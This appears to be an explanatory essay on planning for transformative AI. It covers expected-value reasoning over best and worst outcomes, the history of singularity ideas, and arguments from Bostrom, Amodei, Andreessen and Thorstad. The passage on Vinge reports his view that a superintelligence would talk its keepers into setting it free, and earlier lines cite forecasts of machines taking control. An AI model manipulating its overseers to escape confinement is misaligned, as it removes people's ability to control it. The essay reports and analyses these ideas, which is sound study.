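# Whether the best or the worst possible outcomes should dominate planning for transformative AI

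## Transformative AI and the question of which futures a plan should serve

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is uncertain whether such a change will come and what it would be like. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, survey forecasts that range from an explosion of growth and wealth to the extinction of humanity by AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. They place between these extremes a group of writers, many of them economists, who think both the hopes and the fears are greatly exaggerated. A government or charity that wants to prepare cannot give all these futures equal attention, so it has to decide which ones its plans should mainly serve.

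### What counts as transformative

The definition is Holden Karnofsky's. He set it out in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Because a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

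- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- They could perform, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition.

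Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every field. Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be broader than either term, and it does not require a mind like a person's. A system that did little except propose scientific hypotheses and design experiments to test them could qualify if it sped up science enough.

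Economists often define transformative AI more strictly. Growiec and Prettner reserve the term for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and so could automate all labour. This definition would exclude Karnofsky's surveillance case. The economics paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) gives both definitions. It describes the transformation as not yet having occurred but plausible enough to justify preparing a policy response.

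Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death or the two world wars, and larger than those of the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" therefore usually mean something far smaller than transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "transformative" more loosely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they apply the word to electricity and the internet and expect AI to resemble them, with large effects that take decades to arrive.

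### What planning covers

Planning for transformative AI covers research priorities, public spending, regulation and the pace of development. Karnofsky wrote as a funder choosing what to support. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, because such capacity takes years to build, but should avoid heavy regulation for now. *Planning and Preparedness*, by researchers at RAND, likewise argues that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins.

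California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Some proposals go much further and would require a licence to build or distribute powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such licensing, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) notes that they have since laid out the downsides of extraordinary intervention in general. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

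If the same measures helped in every future, it would hardly matter which future we planned for, and some measures come close. RAND's researchers look for "no regret" investments, which benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems and whistleblower protections among the steps that help regardless of how AI develops.

Other measures conflict with each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that works backwards from imagined failures, describes a conflict between control and distribution. Fear of dangerous systems is a reason to restrict access to the best models, but fear of concentrated power is a reason to spread them widely. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same conflict and doubt that a compromise will resolve it. They think keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but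 would entrench a handful of firms if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Open models would reduce that entrenchment but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

### Probability, tails and expected value

A probability distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over everything that might happen. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives an example about when powerful AI will arrive. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 2028 as the most likely year, or mode, for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he put the chance of such AI by then at only 27%, because his distribution extends over many later years. His median, the date by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

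The tails of a distribution are its unlikely extremes, and the term can describe how AI turns out as well as when it arrives. The central scenario is the median or most likely course, in which AI has large effects spread over decades. The extreme upside covers outcomes far better than today's world, such as very long healthy lives, abundance or a flourishing civilisation beyond Earth. The extreme downside includes human extinction, permanent loss of control over the future, and suffering on a vast scale. Calling these extremes tails assumes that they are unlikely, which some forecasters dispute.

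Ord uses Kokotajlo's figures to show the risk of planning only for the most likely case. The figures imply a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next term and 37% later. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely of the three, would have a 65% chance of being wrong and no hedge against an earlier arrival.

Expected value is the standard way to keep all the cases in view. The planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. For a policy *a* and possible states of the world *s*,

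EV(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the state and *v*(*a*, *s*) is the value of following the policy in that state. Winter and Bullock reason in this way when they defend spending that will probably achieve nothing. Even if there is a 95% chance that the money goes to waste, they write, a 5% chance of improving so important a transition justifies the cost many times over. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the method in order to reject it for AI, on the ground that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities.

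### A worked illustration

The table below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units, to compare three policies: accelerating AI development, continuing with safeguards that reduce the benefit somewhat, and halting. For simplicity, the probabilities are the same for every policy, although real safeguards might also make powerful AI more likely to be controllable.

| Policy | Controllable powerful AI (probability 0.2) | Powerful AI that is hard to control (probability 0.1) | Ordinary AI (probability 0.7) | Expected value |
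|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerate | 100 | −100 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Safeguards | 90 | −40 | 4 | 16.8 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −5 | −3.5 |

For acceleration, the sum is 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.7 × 5 = 20 − 10 + 3.5 = 13.5. This is 3.3 less than the sum for safeguards. A planner who considered only the most likely state, ordinary AI, would compare 5, 4 and −5 and choose acceleration.

If controllable powerful AI were a hundred times as good as the table assumes and nothing else changed, accelerating would win with 1,993.5, against 1,798.8 for safeguards. If only the payoffs in the hard-to-control state were a hundred times as large, halting would win with −3.5, against −379.2 for safeguards and −976.5 for accelerating. If the payoffs in both states were a hundred times as large, safeguards would lead again with 1,402.8, against 1,003.5 for accelerating.

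A tail dominates when the stakes in one unlikely state grow large enough to settle the choice, whatever happens in the state with a 70% chance. This takes much less than a factor of 100. Accelerating overtakes safeguards once the good payoffs are about 2.7 times their original size, and halting becomes best once the bad payoffs are a little over six times theirs. When both tails grow, the choice depends on their relative size, so a planner who examines only one can arrive at either extreme policy. These results assume that the planner maximises expected value. Rules that give extra weight to losses or allow for doubt about the probabilities can rank the policies differently.

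### Two senses in which a future can dominate

A future can dominate a plan because it holds most of the expected value, or because effort makes the most difference there. In the original table, these are two different futures. Under safeguards, controllable powerful AI contributes 18 to the expected value, far more than ordinary AI's 2.8. But accelerating beats safeguards by only 10 points in that state, which adds 2 to the expected value at a probability of 0.2. In the hard-to-control state, safeguards are better by 60 points, which adds 6 at a probability of 0.1. The hard-to-control state therefore determines which policy is better, even though most of the value lies in the controllable one.

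If we add a million to all three of the table's payoffs in the good state, that state holds almost all the expected value, but the ranking of the policies does not change. Multiplying by 100 had a different effect because it also multiplied the gaps between the policies.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines "leverage" as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario happens, so a planner has to weigh leverage together with the scenario's probability. The research note roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research were fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to lower it by perhaps 1.5 points in the 2027 case for the earlier date to offer more leverage. The note finds it plausible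 that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that condition. For funders, the later date seems to offer more leverage because large sums take time to spend well. The estimates are tentative, but they show how two people with the same forecasts could reasonably plan around different futures.

### Whose interests count

The payoffs depend on whose interests count morally. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, while an impersonal view also counts the interests of people whose existence depends on the choice.

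Bostrom (2003) explains in *Astronomical Waste* why the first view, unlike the second, mostly excludes future generations, even though somebody will presumably be alive in 2200. Any action with a significant effect on the future is very likely to change which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people come to exist. Two rival policies therefore lead to populations made up of different people, and typically no future individual is better off under one than under the other.

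The difference greatly changes how bad extinction would be. Counting only people then alive, Bostrom put the loss at roughly 40 years of life for each of some six billion people, a disaster about as large as world poverty or disease. He added that the loss would be far greater if some of them might otherwise have lived long enough to share in a civilisation spread across space. On the impersonal view, the loss includes everyone who might have lived in such a civilisation, and his more cautious estimate was that the group of galaxies around our own could support 10²³ biological humans.

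The person-affecting view can make the upside very large too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom supposes that advanced medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Someone alive today could then gain many centuries from success but lose only an ordinary remaining lifespan through extinction. In the table, this enlarges the good column much more than the bad one, which favours acceleration. The impersonal view enlarges both, which favours safeguards. Bostrom's emphasis differs between the two papers in much the same way, but the table's payoffs are invented, and different ones would not have matched his emphasis so closely.

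### Four positions

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the main source for planning around the best outcomes. He argues that, from a person-affecting standpoint, longer and better lives are worth so much that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His 2003 paper is a starting point for planning around the worst outcomes, since it gives first priority to preventing existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, argues for also improving the futures in which humanity survives, because these may differ greatly in value and the coming century could fix values, institutions and the distribution of power for a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor would plan around what they regard as the median outcome, in which AI spreads gradually and people stay in control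 of it. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if that forecast is wrong.

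## The singularity in futurist writing, from von Neumann to the 2020s

Many of the hopes and fears about transformative AI come from the older idea of a technological singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, as 1/*x* has none when *x* is zero. The earliest well-known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of a fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He mentioned no date and did not record whether von Neumann welcomed the prospect. He noted that von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War were mostly right, but that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war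 never came.

Later writers used the word for at least three different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, separated them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007):

- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so progress speeds up along fairly regular curves.
- The event horizon: once minds smarter than ours exist, we cannot predict what follows.
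- The intelligence explosion: minds that can improve their own design set off a chain of further improvements.

Yudkowsky thought the modest versions of these ideas supported one another but the bold versions conflicted. For example, anyone who extrapolates a smooth curve to 2045 is claiming to predict events beyond the point where, on the second view, prediction fails. His essay classified other people's claims and did not predict a date for the singularity.

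### How growth can reach infinity at a finite date

A quantity *N* grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its size, so that d*N*/d*t* = *aN*. It doubles at regular intervals and remains finite at every future date.

Now suppose the growth rate itself rises with size:

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+ε), with ε > 0.

Starting from *N*₀ at time zero, we can separate the variables and integrate:

*N*₀^(−ε) − *N*^(−ε) = ε*at*, so *N*(*t*) = (*N*₀^(−ε) − ε*at*)^(−1/ε).

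The bracket shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero, and *N* becomes infinite, at

*t*\* = 1/(ε*aN*₀^ε) = 1/(ε*g*₀),

where *g*₀ = *aN*₀^ε is the growth rate at the start. If growth begins at 2% a year and ε is 1, the date is 50 years away. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the half century. If ε is only 0.1, the date is 500 years away. As ε approaches zero the date recedes without limit and exponential growth returns, while a negative ε makes growth slower than exponential.

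No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a model of this kind must fail before *t*\*. We can still infer that if the equation holds for long enough, something drastic has to change by then. Even if infinite consumption were possible, it would not necessarily mean infinite welfare.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, applied this equation to the human population in *Science* in November 1960. They reasoned that crowding may hold back fruit flies in a bottle, but that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at overcoming its environment and grows faster still. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, which ran from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

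*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the calendar year. This corresponds to an ε of about 1.01. The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7%. The authors calculated that Napoleon, with the figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

The predicted doomsday date was Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population mathematician Joel Cohen, who points out that this was von Foerster's birthday and that the day was chosen as a joke. The calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way.

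*News just in* (Hart, 2026) lists the years when the population reached one, two, four and eight billion. The table compares them with the fitted curve.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Fitted curve (billions) | Yearly growth implied by the curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1805 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.4% |
| 1926 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.0% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 | 20% |

The forecast looked good for three decades. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) notes that the population was ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the date. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at over 2% a year, and it fell below 1% by 2020, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The forecast curve required about 14% in 2020. The last two doublings of the population each took 48 years, whereas under the equation the second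 should have taken about half as long as the first. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports a United Nations projection that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The fit failed because the link between prosperity and births reversed. By Hart's figures, women had five children on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to von Foerster and his coauthors, whose paper ended by calling for the average family to be cut to just above two children. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he meant it tongue in cheek, to show that past data will not predict a society able to regulate itself.

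Demographers had objected from the start. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reposts a *Science* news story that includes one of their objections, that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. The story also quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who calls the failure a warning against extrapolating from exceptional circumstances.

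A curve that fits two thousand years of data can therefore be useless for predicting the next sixty if the process behind it changes. This should make us wary of any prediction that gives a date for the singularity, although it does not refute the predictions that depend on AI. In the population version, more people had more ideas, those ideas made it possible to support more people, and the loop broke when richer people had fewer children. If AI systems produced the ideas, their owners could spend the proceeds on more computers, and birth rates would not matter. That loop could break at a different point, and much of the later debate is about where.

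### Accelerating change

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of the human brain and used the falling price of computing to forecast when machines would match it. He arrived at about 2010 for a supercomputer and about 2030 for an ordinary personal computer. He expected robots to displace humanity and did not much mind, because he regarded them as our descendants. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computation than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain.

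The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most famous forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based it on a "law of accelerating returns", by which each generation of technology helps to build the next. He predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. People would merge with this intelligence and largely escape ageing and disease. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Kurzweil discussed the dangers in both books but clearly expected a good outcome.

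Computing power in Kurzweil's projections grows very fast but stays finite, so his singularity is not a mathematical one. The year 2045 is when the curve crosses a threshold he chose, not a special point on the curve itself. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used an earlier book of his, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as one of five case studies of famous AI predictions. They concluded that experts in general are overconfident and that AI forecasts need much wider margins of error.

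Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described an acceleration already under way in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Although he wrote that we were already "past the event horizon", he described the next decade in some detail. He expected AI systems that could work out new insights in 2026, robots able to do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. AI would help researchers build better AI, its economic value would pay for more data centres, and robots would eventually build more robots. He thought the change would feel smooth to people living through it because they would adapt at each step. For the outcome to be good, developers would have to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want) and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

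### The horizon

In a January 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, which we cannot see into. In a 1993 paper, he called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

By then Vinge had also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware. He also said that if the forecast failed because brains were far more powerful than people assumed, hardware progress would level off in the early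 2000s, leaving a golden age that was also an end of progress.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, so a country that forbids one ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought confinement would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find advice to give them that would set it free. He listed human extinction among the possible results and immortality among the best ones. Even the best case disturbed him, because a mind that grew for thousands of years might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

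Vinge wrote that people could still set the initial conditions, and he made several guesses about the later world himself. He therefore did not treat the horizon as absolute, which would have made planning for the world beyond it pointless and left only the approach to it to plan for. A contributor to a debate on his essay, collected as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, suggested that we might understand simple things about posthuman behaviour without following posthuman thought, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution. This seems right, since a weak player who faces a chess champion can predict the result without predicting the moves. This weaker horizon widens the range of outcomes planners face without making them all equally likely.

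### The intelligence explosion

The third idea explains the horizon. The computing pioneer Alan Turing came close to this idea in 1951. He said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then be possible at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He expected medicine to make giant strides every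 month, but he also expected unemployment, and overpopulation as disease disappeared. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

Good (1965) gave the better-known version three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that people would more likely than not build the first one in the twentieth century. The machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided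 that it was "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. This condition is easily lost when the passage is quoted, and the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before it.

The step from better machines to an explosion needs more than the definition gives. An ultraintelligent machine could improve its successor by 10%, that one could improve the next by 5%, and the series could converge on a modest ceiling. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote AI for human-level machine intelligence, AI+ for intelligence beyond that of the cleverest human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he put at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises, each with the proviso that nothing intervenes to stop it:

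1. There will be AI before long, by which he meant within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can produce a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He listed an end to disease and poverty among the possible benefits and an end to the human race among the dangers, and argued that even a small chance of a singularity would justify thinking about how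 to influence it.

### The same forecast as hope and as warning

Good and Chalmers each traced both great benefit and great harm to one mechanism. The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, likewise saw great danger in technologies that Kurzweil welcomed. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (*Wired*, 2000) grew out of a conversation with Kurzweil and accepted much of his forecast, including machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by about 2030. Joy was alarmed that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person might do unlimited damage. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large state projects, but these technologies might need only knowledge. He therefore proposed that humanity abandon some lines of research. Kurzweil thought this unworkable,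 and also wrong, given the suffering that the same research could relieve.

The two men disagreed about control but hardly at all about speed. An intelligence explosion would give somebody or something enormous power, and whether the result was good or bad would depend on who held that power and for what purpose. Evidence that an explosion is coming should therefore raise the probability of both the extreme upside and the extreme downside, and lower that of the central scenario. A planner cannot tell from that evidence alone whether to speed AI up or hold it back.

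### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) he argued that the answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. A standard formula for output *Y* from capital *K* (which includes computers) and labour *L* is

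*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α sets the relative importance of capital, and the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, output can grow without limit as capital accumulates, even with a fixed number of workers. If computers also keep getting better, the growth rate keeps rising. This is a milder singularity than von Foerster's because output remains finite on every date.

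If σ is below 1, labour is a bottleneck. With α = 0.3, σ = 0.5 and one unit each of capital and labour to start, increasing capital without limit would raise output by only 43%. The slow-growing parts of the economy also come to dominate it if consumers spend a shrinking share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest.

Nordhaus reasoned that if σ were high enough to produce a singularity, some signs should appear beforehand: productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and capital's share of national income should rise. He concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of his tests were negative, including the one for productivity growth. Capital's share of income had risen, as had information technology's share of capital, but so slowly that by his extrapolations a singularity was on the order of a century away.

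Nordhaus's data predate the present generation of AI. Past computers replaced some kinds of labour and made others more valuable, so the σ he measured need not apply to systems that can do most of the remaining work. Growth statistics may also give little warning. In the equation above with ε = 1, yearly growth is 1% a century before the date when growth becomes infinite, 2% fifty years before it and still only 10% ten years before. His tests of income shares are less affected by this problem because the changes they measure should come earlier. They are good evidence that no such process was under way by the late 2010s, and they remain worth tracking.

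### Thorstad's critique and the replies to it

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim about growth that needs strong evidence, and he argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not provided it. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, for instance, assumes the sustained growth that needs explaining.

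Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A formula from growth economics helps to show what follows. Let *A* be the level of a technology and *R* the research effort:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*A*^φ*R*^λ.

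The constant δ sets the overall pace, φ measures how much past progress helps further progress, and λ measures how well extra effort produces results. If AI does the research, *R* rises with *A*. If it rises in proportion, d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(φ+λ), which is the equation for finite-time growth with ε = φ + λ − 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, ε is 0.2 and there is an explosion, even though each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. With φ = 0.2 and λ = 0.6, ε is −0.2 and progress is slower than exponential.

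The fact that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion. On a steady path, ε is positive if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of the technology. Bloom's chip figures easily meet this condition, with about 21 doublings of density from little more than four doublings of researchers. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered the same question for AI software and thought the returns were probably high enough for an explosion, though the evidence was thin.

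Thorstad objects that the chip figures measure transistors, not intelligence. In fields such as chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady gains in performance. If research ability likewise rises only by a fixed step each time *A* doubles, *R* grows much more slowly than *A*, and the equation does not make *A* infinite at any finite date as long as φ is below 1. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that steady gains on a test may bring accelerating gains in what a system can do, since a slightly better researcher sometimes solves a problem that a thousand slightly worse ones could not. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so this reply is hard to test and the proportionality thesis is equally hard to establish.

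He also objects that one slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the rest becomes. AI researchers who need scarce chips or months-long experiments would face this kind of bottleneck, which a σ below 1 describes. His remaining objection is that computing has physical limits of size and energy. These limits rule out infinite improvement, which nobody seriously expected, but largely leave open how far improvement could go before reaching them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits thinking machines far more efficient than today's data centres.

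Thorstad's critique shows that Good should not have said an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It does much less to show that an explosion is very improbable, because that depends on whether a quantity nobody has measured well is above or below a threshold, and it could be either. Thorstad also argues that doubts about the singularity weaken the case for treating AI as an existential risk. They weaken versions of the case in which one system rapidly outgrows everyone else, but have less force against versions that need only many systems somewhat more capable than people. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI doesn't require an explosion.

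## The case for planning around the best outcomes

People who would plan around the best outcomes argue that the present is already dangerous. Bostrom uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing. If advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, any policy that postpones it lets people die who would otherwise have lived, and a plan that counts only the people AI might kill omits those deaths.

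### Accelerationism

The investor Marc Andreessen put this argument bluntly in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, are "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together. Most of the text is a general defense of technology and free markets and opposes regulation. The manifesto is among the best-known statements of accelerationism, the view that society should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as it can. Andreessen's firm still promotes it, and in January 2026 reposted a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

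Even if slowing AI would lead to deaths, it doesn't follow that slowing it is murder. Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to develop something that would have saved them. Andreessen could reject that distinction, but then anyone who caused an avoidable disaster by rushing AI would be a murderer too. He would have to estimate the deaths on each side to compare them, and the manifesto includes neither estimate.

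A 2023 commentary in Fortune pointed out that AI could also end lives, and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. A government could slow the largest general-purpose models and leave drug-discovery tools alone, so accelerationists need some reason to think that the great medical gains depend on the general systems that other people fear.

### The benefits Amodei expects

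In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, offers a reason to plan around the best outcomes. He imagines a system more intelligent than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Unlike a tool that only analyses existing data, it would do the whole of a biologist's job, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

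Amodei does not expect intelligence to transform medicine overnight, since cells grow at their own speed and good data are scarce. But he thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, accounts for over half of progress in biology, and that these discoveries depend mainly on talent. The same few researchers tend to make them, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

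His list of what this might bring includes:

- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and cures for most mental illness
- a human lifespan of about 150 years

After that, he writes, medicine might improve fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want, though biology may not allow it.

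The evidence for these forecasts is uneven. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and a century at that rate would cut them by 87%, so his figure for cancer is only a little higher than a century of the existing trend, compressed into a shorter period. His forecast for lifespan is weaker. He says another doubling would be "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Slowing ageing is a different problem. Some existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, which is better evidence for his forecast.

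Amodei is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. It would take about ten, because an income of $2,000 growing at 20% a year reaches only about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten.

Although Amodei believes the upside is enormous, he says he will go on talking mostly about risks. He thinks market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. An accelerationist could reply that markets do not always deliver, citing Amodei's own examples of nuclear power and supersonic flight, which he thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back.

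### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom addresses the comparison that Andreessen avoided. His paper partly responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI development. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, but the chances add up and death comes within months. The operation concentrates the danger into a single day and offers many healthy years if it succeeds, so a sensible patient may accept a risk that would be mad for someone in good health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one other writers had made with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

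The surgery analogy is right about the baseline, since everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. It fits less well in other respects, because the patient's children and the rest of the world survive a failed operation, and the patient has normally agreed to it. Bostrom's critics concentrate on these two differences.

### The go/no-go test

In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30).

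The estimate of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch comes from holding the yearly risk of death constant at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. If this risk is *m*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and adding up these chances over all future years gives an expected 1/*m* more years of life. With *m* at 0.0007, this is about 1,400 years.

Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching gives 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x* and nothing otherwise, so it raises life expectancy if

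(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

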